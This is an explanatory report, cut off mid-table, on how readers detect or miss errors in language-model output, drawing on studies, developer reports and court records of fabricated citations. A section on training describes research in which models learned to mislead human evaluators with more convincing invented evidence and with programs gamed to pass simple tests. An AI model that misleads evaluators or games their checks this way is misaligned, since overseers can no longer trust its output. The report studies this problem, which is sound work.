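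People accepted false statements significantly less often when the text was vague than when it contained highlighted errors. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people rejected true statements, so there was no clear loss of trust in correct text. But removing or blurring an error doesn't help anyone detect it, since participants who never read the false claim could reject it for lack of support in the text.

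The advantage of removal also depends on perfect labels. If software as imprecise as Yamada and Arase's detector removed the text, more than half of what it deleted would be sound, and most of the contradictions would stay. The text would then have new omissions and still contain some of the most plausible errors. If trust rose as it did in the experiment, the reader would also be less inclined to check.

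Colouring text by degrees may work better than marking it true or false. In a 2024 study that Do and Geyer summarise, people preferred a design that gave every phrase a background colour based on how factual it was estimated to be. They found answers easier to check with coloured text than with plain text, and they trusted the system more. But people could find checking easier and trust the system more without detecting more errors, especially if the estimates were wrong.

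### Citations and explanations

A citation lets readers check an answer, but it can also make them less likely to do so. The physicians who worked with CORA gave up correct answers far more often when a source seemed to support the system's wrong answer. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) cites research in which merely showing a citation raised trust, even when the source was irrelevant. People who opened an irrelevant source trusted the answer much less.

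In a pilot study, six people answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Each answer linked to either a supporting page or an unrelated one, and some began with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70 percent of the answers with this phrase and 30 percent of those without it. After opening a source, they accepted 58 percent of the answers with a supporting page and 16 percent of those with an unrelated one.

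An unrelated source doesn't make an answer false, so this may be worse judgement than it looks. If about half of the answers that people checked were correct, as in the whole set, people must have rejected at least two thirds of the correct answers that had an unrelated source. Sohn and colleagues don't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so the rates of detection and false alarms are unknown.

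The averages also imply that when participants left a source unopened, they accepted nearly every answer if the source was unrelated, but only about 62 percent if it was a supporting page. This difference is odd because they had seen neither kind of source. With six participants, this and the other results could be due to chance.

Model-written explanations are riskier in one respect, because they usually contain nothing a reader can check independently. In the melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong suggestions with a written explanation lowered the accuracy of members of the public more than correct ones raised it. At those rates, explained suggestions would improve average accuracy only if more than about 61 percent of them were correct. Many current systems would exceed that rate on familiar tasks, so people using them could do better overall while still being misled by the wrong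 answers.

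## Whether better models leave errors that are harder to see

Developers train many language models on people's ratings, and raters can mark down only errors they notice. Suppose a rater compares two answers about a bridge. If one gives an absurd opening date, he prefers the other, and training makes such mistakes less likely. But if he overlooks a wrong date, he may prefer the answer that contains it, which makes similar answers more likely.

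In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a high predicted rating doesn't guarantee that people would approve of an answer or that it is correct.

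Such training could remove only obvious errors. If a model made 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and training removed 70 of the obvious ones, the subtle share would rise from 20 to 67 percent with no new subtle errors, and readers would be better off. But training could also make wrong answers more convincing, so that readers miss errors they would once have caught. Either change would make the remaining errors subtler on average, so it matters which one a study has measured.

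### Wrong answers in place of no answer

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a conference timetable. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings and used software to sort about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

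Larger models gave more correct answers, as did models tuned with instructions or human feedback. But the tuned models also gave more incorrect answers because they avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. The untuned models often produced text that nobody could read as an answer, so their failures were easy to see. The tuned models tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead.

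GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and still failed some that people considered easy. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which users could safely assume a model would either answer correctly or decline.

They also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' answers were correct. Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On other questions, they accepted wrong answers too often for their checking to be a reliable safeguard. The article reports these results by question difficulty, not by model, so they don't show whether people miss more of the errors made by newer models.

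### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested that directly by having people judge outputs from the same model before and after RLHF. They used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

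The question-answering model had two versions, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
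|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators accepted more wrong outputs on the same questions. A drop in obvious errors therefore doesn't fully explain the change. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it either, because the evaluators spent about as much time as before, and slightly more on programs.

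Greater trust doesn't seem to explain it either. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and the evaluators' overall error rate rose by 14.4. If the model's accuracy stayed exactly the same, practically all the additional approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. Evaluators who had only become more trusting would probably have approved more correct programs too.

The outputs suggest how this happened. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The corresponding program written before training passed 58.3 percent of the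 full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

The experiment's design partly explains the programming result. Wen and colleagues trained that model by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests in the collection, not by using human ratings. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. People who check programs with simple tests will probably miss the errors of a model trained to pass such tests. The Chatbot Arena version is better evidence because its training signal came from ordinary users' preferences.

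When the researchers rewarded correct outputs instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval makes errors more convincing, but that improving a model does not always do so. How much this applies to a current model depends on how much its training rewarded answers people liked and how much it rewarded verified answers.

### Later comparisons

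Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Wen and colleagues with a current model. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the problems they had described, from models including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and selected examples can't show how common the problems are.

Developers' test results give a better idea of whether models still answer when they should decline. Zhou and colleagues measured this tendency as

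Wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + avoided questions)

A score of 100 percent means that the model never declines a question it can't answer correctly. The table applies the formula to later OpenAI models. The SimpleQA figures come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The PersonQA figures come from a system card (a developer's report on a model's safety and performance) that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Where a source gives only the right and wrong answers, the table lists the rest as "declined".

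| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | PersonQA | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | SimpleQA | 46% | 49% | 5% | 91% |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | SimpleQA | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |

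Compared with o1, o3 gave more right answers, more wrong answers and fewer refusals, which fits the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found. In contrast, the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got almost as many questions right as o4-mini but gave about a third as many wrong answers, because it declined more than half the questions. Better models therefore don't inevitably decline fewer questions. OpenAI attributes guessing largely to scoreboards that rank models by accuracy, which give no credit for declining to answer.

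But models still guess. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 answered about 50 percent of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, with a hallucination rate of about 89 percent. Since half the answers were right, the 89 percent must be a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it can be compared with the last column of the table.

Search tools can have the same problem. Fortune (2025) reports on a test in which Columbia University's Tow Center asked eight AI products to identify and cite news articles. Together they were wrong more than 60 percent of the time and rarely indicated uncertainty. Computing's *AI search engines plagued by inaccuracy* reports that ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries and that 57 percent of its answers were completely incorrect. These tests took place in early 2025 and included no earlier versions of the tools, so they don't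 show a trend.

One comparison suggests that a subtle type of error became more common. *AI research summaries 'exaggerate findings', study warns* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that AI summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised the results much more often than the papers' authors or expert reviewers did, and that the newest models were among the worst. A summary might say that a drug works when the paper says only that it helped the patients in one trial. Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice the missing qualification, but the comparison did not measure how often readers noticed such errors.

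*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* gives a different kind of indirect support. The models answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly, and their errors were concentrated in questions that required conditional probability calculations or involved changing scientific knowledge. Models from different companies also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so a student who consulted a second model could get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation. The study tested the models' accuracy but not whether students or geneticists would spot the errors.

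### Error rates in developers' reports

Developers increasingly report how many of a model's claims are false and how many of its responses contain a major error. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), OpenAI reported that 9.6 percent of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9 percent of GPT-4o's, and that 44 percent fewer responses contained a major factual error. Aigazine gives later figures from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, for which a model with web access graded answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations.

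| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The percentages in the two columns differ so much because a response can contain dozens of claims. The 9.6 percent for GPT-5 and the 1.1 percent for GPT-5 Thinking come from different reports and apparently from different versions of the model, so they don't show an improvement.

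Neither press account defines a major error. The term could refer to potential harm or to how much an error distorts the answer, as the severity scales for clinical notes and transcripts show. The figures also don't show a consistent shift towards major errors. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, responses with a major error fell by 44 percent and incorrect claims fell by 26 percent. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, responses with a major error fell by 34 percent and incorrect claims fell by about 47 percent. Differences in answer length could explain some of this.

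An outside test found a much smaller improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports that Vectara, a company that sells AI systems for searching documents, measured hallucination rates of 1.49 percent for GPT-4o and 1.4 percent for GPT-5. Vectara's test measures how faithful a model's output is to a supplied source, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures for factual claims.

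OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use, because these conversations are especially likely to produce hallucinations.

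Like the questionnaire by Müller and colleagues, this test depends on what users notice, so it contains few of the errors they can't see. The measure of repeated errors therefore mostly shows progress on errors that at least one user caught. The measure that counts any error can include subtler ones, but only in conversations where somebody noticed an error by the earlier model. A model could improve greatly on both measures while making as many subtle errors as before on other subjects.

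### The report of "more confidently wrong" answers

*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) says that AI tools "might be hallucinating less" and that the real trouble is convincing false answers, but it cites no study that measured whether wrong answers have become more confident. A website that summarises other outlets' articles covered it under the headline *AI tools produce fewer hallucinations but more confidently wrong answers, study warns*, which seems to describe such a study.

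Axios mentions three pieces of research on related subjects, but as it describes them, none compares older models with newer ones. In a Yale study, medical students used AI drafts to revise their clinical notes, and the drafts often omitted details such as how long symptoms had lasted. A Harvard study found that when consultants challenged a model's answers, it responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques. The third, a paper from March 2026, examined why service workers fail to check AI output.

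### Fewer errors and lower detection

Even if errors do become harder to notice, readers can still end up with fewer undetected ones. The share of answers with an undetected error is

Undetected errors = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose each wrong answer contains one error. The share of wrong answers falls from 10 to 2 percent, while the detection rate falls from 80 to 30 percent:

| | Older model | Newer model |
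|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 10% | 2% |
| Answers with an error that readers notice | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| Answers with an error that readers miss | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Share of errors that readers miss | 20% | 70% |

Errors fall by 80 percent, but undetected errors fall by only 30 percent. The remaining errors are much subtler on average, yet someone who reads the same number of answers is still better off. That advantage disappears if the newer model's apparent reliability leads him to read about 43 percent more answers. He would also find it harder to judge the newer model from experience, because he misses more than two errors for every one he notices, whereas with the older model he notices four for every one he misses.

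A smaller improvement in accuracy could leave him worse off. If the error rate fell only to 4 percent and he caught 30 percent of the errors, undetected errors would rise from 2.0 to 2.8 percent of answers. As a rough estimate, if the acceptance rates in Wen and colleagues' experiment applied to all of the models' errors, the error rate would have to fall by 33 to 38 percent to keep the number of undetected errors the same.

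For current models, developers have measured error rates on their own tests, but nobody seems to have measured how detection has changed. Researchers planted errors in the trial where doctors used ChatGPT-5.1, and the dermatologists who used CORA saw only one system. The fall from 80 to 30 percent is therefore only an assumption.

Researchers could measure the change by giving an older and a newer model the same questions, identifying the errors each made without being told to, and showing answers from both models to similar readers under the same time limit. Both sets of answers would need the same proportion of errors, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Finding enough errors would be expensive. If 2 percent of the newer model's answers were wrong, experts would have to check about 10,000 answers to find 200 errors, including the hardest to see.

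## What public records, user reports and surveys show

Courts, scientific conferences and app stores accumulate examples of false output from language models, so researchers can study real errors without checking thousands of answers to find them. But these records are a biased sample because they include only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

### Court filings

The best records come from courts, because the opposing side has a motive to look for mistakes and judges often describe them in public decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects these decisions in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. In most entries, a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, although in a few the use of AI is only alleged.

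Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the database had 2,184 entries on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. By its count, 885 of the American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain the error. Of the 587 involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction.

The number of cases rose very quickly in 2025 but has since levelled off. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, Charlotin describes a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. The growth of Charlotin's list roughly matches this. It had 912 entries in late January 2026 and 1,522 at the end of May, and it grew by about five a day both before and after that point.

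In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports that his smaller British collection has reached 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed entries, up from the two or three cases he knew of in February 2025. In 64 percent of the entries, the person responsible had no lawyer. Lee warns that this doesn't show that people without lawyers make errors more often than lawyers do. Judges and opponents may also check unrepresented people's filings more closely.

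Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated material, misrepresented sources, false quotations and outdated law, and one filing can contain several kinds. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that became a standard warning to lawyers, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for an injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's entry for the case lists ten fabrications, seven misrepresentations and one false quotation. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the precedents, the two lawyers submitted copies of the supposed decisions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

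The table shows how often each kind of error appears in 100 entries from Charlotin's list, the 50 newest at the end of May 2026 and the 50 newest in late January.

| Kind of error | Entries that include it | Entries with no other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated material, mostly cases that do not exist | 89 | 38 |
| Real source misrepresented | 45 | 1 |
| False quotation | 24 | 6 |

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis by LawDistrict that counted individual errors instead of decisions. Of 3,609 errors, 53 percent were fabricated citations, 26 percent misrepresented real cases and 20 percent were false quotations. Fabrications are the most common error in both counts, but misrepresentations are also common. In the table, 42 of the 45 entries that include a misrepresentation also include a fabrication.

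### Why invented cases dominate the record

An invented case takes less work to find than a misdescribed one, so the record would probably look much the same whether or not models invent cases more often than they misdescribe them.

An opposing lawyer can search a legal database for an invented case, find nothing, and within minutes have good reason to complain to the judge, even without understanding the point of law. A false quotation takes a little longer to detect because she has to open the decision and search for the words.

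A misdescribed case exists, and any quotation from it may be accurate, so it can pass checks for both. To find the error, someone checking the citation has to read the decision, which may run to dozens of pages, and work out whether it supports the claim. Lawyers also disagree in good faith about what decisions mean, so a judge may treat the misdescription as a weak argument and never mention AI. Charlotin's database would then have no entry for it.

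Suppose, for illustration, that court filings contain 1,000 invented cases and 3,000 misdescribed ones, and that courts expose half of the inventions but only 5 percent of the misdescriptions. The record would then contain 500 inventions and 150 misdescriptions. Inventions would seem more than three times as common as misdescriptions, although they are actually a third as common.

This could explain why misrepresentations so rarely appear alone. Once a judge finds an invented case, he has a reason to read the real ones too. Another possible explanation is that people who don't check whether a case exists probably don't read the others either, so careless filings would contain both kinds of error. To find out how much each explanation matters, researchers would have to read every source in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. The EBU and BBC audited news answers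 this way, but nobody seems to have done the same for court filings.

One entry gives direct evidence of an undercount. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's own reference-checking program flagged at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations in the brief, but the entry's category lists only fabrication. The flags suggest, but don't prove, that some misrepresentations go uncounted even in cases that reach the database.

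Correcting an obvious error can also leave a subtle one behind. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup. Anyone who read only the revised filing would have had no fake case to look up, but its legal claims had no more support than before.

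Researchers also tend to measure errors that are easy to check. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been ChatGPT's free default. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The rate was around 25 percent for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 percent for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. They point out that these rates cover only the most obvious hallucinations and leave out real cases cited for something they do not support. A lower rate therefore wouldn't show that a model described the cases it cites more accurately.

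The same study found that newer models cite more cases per document and draw on more obscure ones. Other decisions had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but the typical case from one version of GPT-4o only 105 times. A judge may recognise a misdescription of a famous precedent from memory, but would have to read the decision to catch a misdescription of an obscure one.

Software can do some of this checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using search tools. GPT-5 reliably found invented cases and mismatched names. It caught 95.2 percent of altered quotations and 83.2 percent of misdescribed cases, but only 52.8 percent of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. A wrong page number usually does little harm, but a misdescribed ruling could decide a case.

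Overall, the program detected 84.4 percent of the errors and had an F1 of 55.0 percent, which together imply that only about 41 percent of its flags were correct. The researchers had put errors in half of the excerpts, so the proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary briefs. A lawyer would still have to read many sound citations to confirm the program's findings.

### Legal tools that link to real documents

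A lookup is even less useful when a research tool cites only real documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues, counts both false statements and false claims that a source supports a statement as hallucinations.

Suppose a tool tells a tenant that he has 14 days to answer an eviction notice and links to a real decision about parking. If the deadline is correct, the answer is true but the source doesn't support it. If the real deadline is 7 days, the answer is also false, and the tenant could lose his home. In both cases, he could discover that the source is irrelevant by clicking on the link. If the tool had linked to a real decision about evictions that set a different deadline, he would have to read it to find the error.

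LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues, who tested tools from LexisNexis and other companies, consider this true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. By that standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling against school segregation, in reply to every question and never hallucinate. Under the researchers' definition, the tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These rates combine both failures and come from tools that are now more than two years old.

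Such tools already appear in the court records. Most entries don't identify the software, but Vaquill found that 117 American entries involving lawyers do. About 57 of them named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. If lawyers move to tools that rarely invent cases, the number of new entries could fall more than the number of misdescribed sources does.

### False references in published work

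Scientific references have a similar weakness, because a reviewer can look up a title much faster than he can read the paper, and many don't do even that. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 77 percent of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. In that survey, 87 percent of researchers said they always verify references from AI, but 42 percent copied formatted references into their papers without checking. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29 percent gave both answers. Some of them may have copied only references that did not come from AI, but the figures are a reason to distrust what people report about their own checking.

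*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 false citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2025, and classified 66 percent as total fabrications. In 29 percent, an identifier or working link led to an unrelated paper. A reviewer who only checked that the link opened would have missed the error, but anyone who compared the titles would have caught it.

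Citations taken directly from models show a different mix of errors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared the citations it could not verify with an index of real publications. Only 6 percent bore no detectable resemblance to anything in the index. Another 58.3 percent were probably real papers that narrowly failed the matching test, and 31 percent were corrupted versions of real titles. Without the probably real papers, the share of outright inventions rises to about 14 percent, compared with 66 percent in the NeurIPS sample.

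A selection effect would produce this gap. Someone who looks up a slightly wrong title will often find the real paper and assume that the author made a typing mistake, so the error never enters a collection of hallucinations. However, the two studies define fabrication differently and examined different citations, so the selection effect may explain only part of the gap.

An earlier comparison by Walters and Wilder (2023) suggests that inventions can decline faster than distortions. They found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's citations were entirely fabricated, compared with 18 percent of GPT-4's. Of the citations to real works, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. As a share of all citations, these errors hardly changed, from about 19 to 20 percent. GPT-4 made far fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them were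 in references to real works.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes a way to estimate the number of false references without judging each one. Even before language models came into use, some references matched no known work, because authors made mistakes and no index contains every publication. The researchers measured that share and treated any later excess as a sign of hallucination. If 3 percent of references failed to match before and 4 percent did afterwards, the excess would be one reference in a hundred.

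This doesn't depend on what reviewers notice, but it misses real papers cited for claims they don't contain, because those references still match. None of these reference studies measured how often that happens.

Similar errors have been found in books after publication. Scientific American reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is shaping public discussion, contained more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations from AI. Its author acknowledged them in May 2026. Quotations are among the easier things to check because the people quoted can often say whether they used those words. A slightly distorted summary of someone's argument is harder to prove wrong.

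### What users report

App-store reviewers also complain about hallucinations. A 2025 analysis of their reviews by Massenon and colleagues, cited by Müller and colleagues, found recurring complaints about fabricated content, missing or invented sources, confident wrong answers and failure to correct mistakes on request.

Users can report only the errors they noticed, as with the questionnaire that Müller and colleagues designed, and someone who accepted a false answer might give the same app five stars. The complaints are useful for learning what annoys people, but they can't show how common each error is.

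Surveys reach people who never write reviews, but like reviews, they miss hallucinations that users didn't notice. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68 percent said they had experienced hallucinations and 18 percent said they had not.

Among those with experience, 58 percent said they recognised hallucinations mainly by poor content quality. Another 5 percent mentioned intuition or common sense. One participant recalled answers that were "inconsistent or simply wrong". Such signs reveal obvious errors, but a well-written answer with a plausible wrong date has no visible flaw. The 58 percent figure therefore applies only to errors that people caught.

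The 18 percent who reported no experience of hallucinations may well have seen some without knowing it. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." If one answer in a hundred contained an error, someone who read 200 answers would have an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one. The real chance depends on how people use the model, and some participants only had it shorten or rearrange their own writing.

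The survey changed what some people thought about their past experience. It included an example of a hallucination, and after seeing it, one participant worried about all the texts ChatGPT had summarised for them. The example gave the participant a reason to doubt those summaries but no information about whether they were accurate. Checking them would have meant reading the originals, which the participant had presumably used the summaries to avoid.

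Many people don't check at the time either. The paper cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on output without verifying it. People who never check can report only errors that look wrong or cause trouble later. Test sets built from errors that users flagged have the same limitation.

### Reviews of code written by agents

Software projects are another source of public records. An agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, can propose a change to a project by submitting a pull request. People review the request, and their comments often remain public.

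*More Code, Less Reuse*, a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, examined code changes by AI agents in crewAI, a Python project. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), the agents often ignored opportunities to reuse existing code, yet reviewers responded to their code with more neutral or positive emotion than to code written by people.

Suppose a project already has a function that calculates delivery dates, and an agent writes a second one. Both work, so the tests pass. Months later, a programmer corrects the first function to allow for public holidays but doesn't know about the second, which still returns delivery dates that fall on Christmas Day. The agent's change looked correct on its own, so a reviewer would have needed to know what the rest of the project contained to notice the problem.

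The finding is consistent with reviewers overlooking faults that aren't visible in the change itself, but it doesn't prove that they do. A reviewer may notice duplicated code and decide it isn't worth an argument, or may write more politely about an agent's work because there is no colleague to be frustrated with. The study covers one project, and the tone of a comment is only an indirect sign of what the reviewer noticed.

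A lack of review comments is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the code was good, that the reviewer missed a fault or that nobody read the code carefully. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also describes a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues, in which people intervened in a smaller share of pull requests written by agents than of those written by people. The typical pull request in every group had no comments attached to specific lines of code.

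However, another analysis, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found signs of more work. Across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. Both findings could be true if agents' changes attract comments less often but take longer to settle when they do. Neither study compared the comments with a full list of the faults in the code, so they can't show what share the reviewers caught.

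### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two people who check the same document independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors.

The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If she also found half of all the errors in the document, her 10 are half of the total, so the total is 20:

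Estimated total = (errors found by first × errors found by second) ÷ errors found by both = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

That leaves 4 errors that neither reviewer found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

With so few errors, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had shared 5 errors instead of 6, the estimate would be 24 errors in total, 7 of them unseen. If they had shared 7, it would be about 17 in total, 2 of them unseen.

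A larger problem is that the method assumes the errors one reviewer found are no easier for the other to find than the rest. Suppose the document also cites 10 real sources for claims they don't support, and neither reviewer opens those sources. The reviewers' counts stay at 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate stays at 20, but the document now contains 30 errors, 14 of them unseen. The estimate is too low because both reviewers miss the same subtle errors, which the method is supposed to reveal.

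False alarms usually make the estimate too high. If 2 of the 12 errors the first reviewer reported were correct statements that the second reviewer had accepted, the estimated total should have been about 17. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error before doing the calculation.

Reviewers can reduce the bias by opening every source and estimating invented, misquoted and misdescribed citations separately. This avoids assuming that a misdescribed case is as easy to find as an invented one, though some misdescriptions would still be harder to find than others.

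Comparing Charlotin's British entries with Lee's tracker could give a similar estimate of how many court decisions about hallucinations both have missed, if they compiled their lists independently. But it couldn't show how many false citations the courts missed, because both lists depend on a court noticing a problem.

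## When a subtle error costs more than an obvious one

Even an accurate count of the errors that reviewers missed wouldn't show how much those errors cost. The usual argument that a subtle error costs more than an obvious one has four premises:

- Readers catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones.
- An error that someone catches costs only the time it takes to repair.
- An error that nobody catches leads to a loss, because someone acts on it.
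- A subtle error would cause about as large a loss as an obvious one.

The first premise is true by definition, although the definition leaves open how big the difference is. The others can fail.

### The cost of one error

The argument can be written as a formula:

Expected cost = d × r + (1 − d) × L

Here d is the chance that someone notices the error before it does damage, r is the cost of repairing it, and L is the loss if someone acts on it.

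Suppose a model puts a wrong price in a quotation. Correcting the draft takes 5 minutes, but fixing the problem after the customer has accepted takes 600 minutes. The table uses these times, with detection rates of 95 percent for an obvious error and 30 percent for a subtle one. All of these figures are invented.

| | Obvious error | Subtle error |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 minutes | 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 minutes |
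| Loss | 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes | 0.70 × 600 = 420 minutes |
| Expected cost | 34.75 minutes | 421.5 minutes |

On average, the subtle error wastes about 12 times as much time as the obvious one. Setting 0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × L equal to 34.75 gives an L of 47.5 minutes, so the obvious error would waste more time only if the subtle error's loss, L, fell below about 8 percent of the obvious error's.

Measured detection rates give a much smaller difference. In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, readers failed to mark about 71 percent of minor alterations and 47 percent of major ones as inaccurate. With the same repair time and loss as before, the expected time lost is about 430 minutes for a minor alteration and 285 for a major one, a ratio of only 1.5. The minor alteration still has the higher expected loss only if missing it loses at least two thirds as much time as missing the major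 one.

The result depends partly on how "unsure" ratings are counted. If unsure readers look the answer up and find the error, the ratio rises to about 1.9, and the minor alteration has the greater expected loss unless the loss from missing it is less than about half that from missing the major one. The major alterations were also only barely obvious, so the gap would be wider for errors that nearly everyone notices.

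### The cost of checking

The formula leaves out the time people spend checking, and they spend most of that time on correct output. To find a subtle error, a reader may have to look up many statements that turn out to be true.

Suppose he receives 1,000 answers, 20 of which contain a subtle error like the one above. Checking takes 3 minutes per answer and raises his chance of catching an error from 30 to 95 percent. Without checking, he loses 20 × 421.5 = 8,430 minutes to the errors. With checking, he loses 20 × 34.75 = 695 minutes to them and spends 3,000 minutes on the checking itself. Checking therefore saves him 4,735 minutes, although he spends 2,940 of the 3,000 minutes on answers with nothing wrong. With fewer than about 8 errors in the 1,000 answers, checking would take more time than it saved.

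Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person would check. In his model, a worker searches a draft at a steady pace, and if it contains an error, he takes κ minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

A subtle error has a larger κ. Lijo shows that a worker who knows the model's error rate, q, keeps the total cost lowest by checking each draft for

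V = κ × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = κ ÷ (L − r)

If the error rate is below q₀, checking isn't worth the time. The next table applies these formulas to a model that makes an error in 10 percent of drafts, with a repair time of 10 minutes and a loss of 600.

| Average time to find the error | Best checking time per draft | Drafts with an error that gets through | Total expected cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
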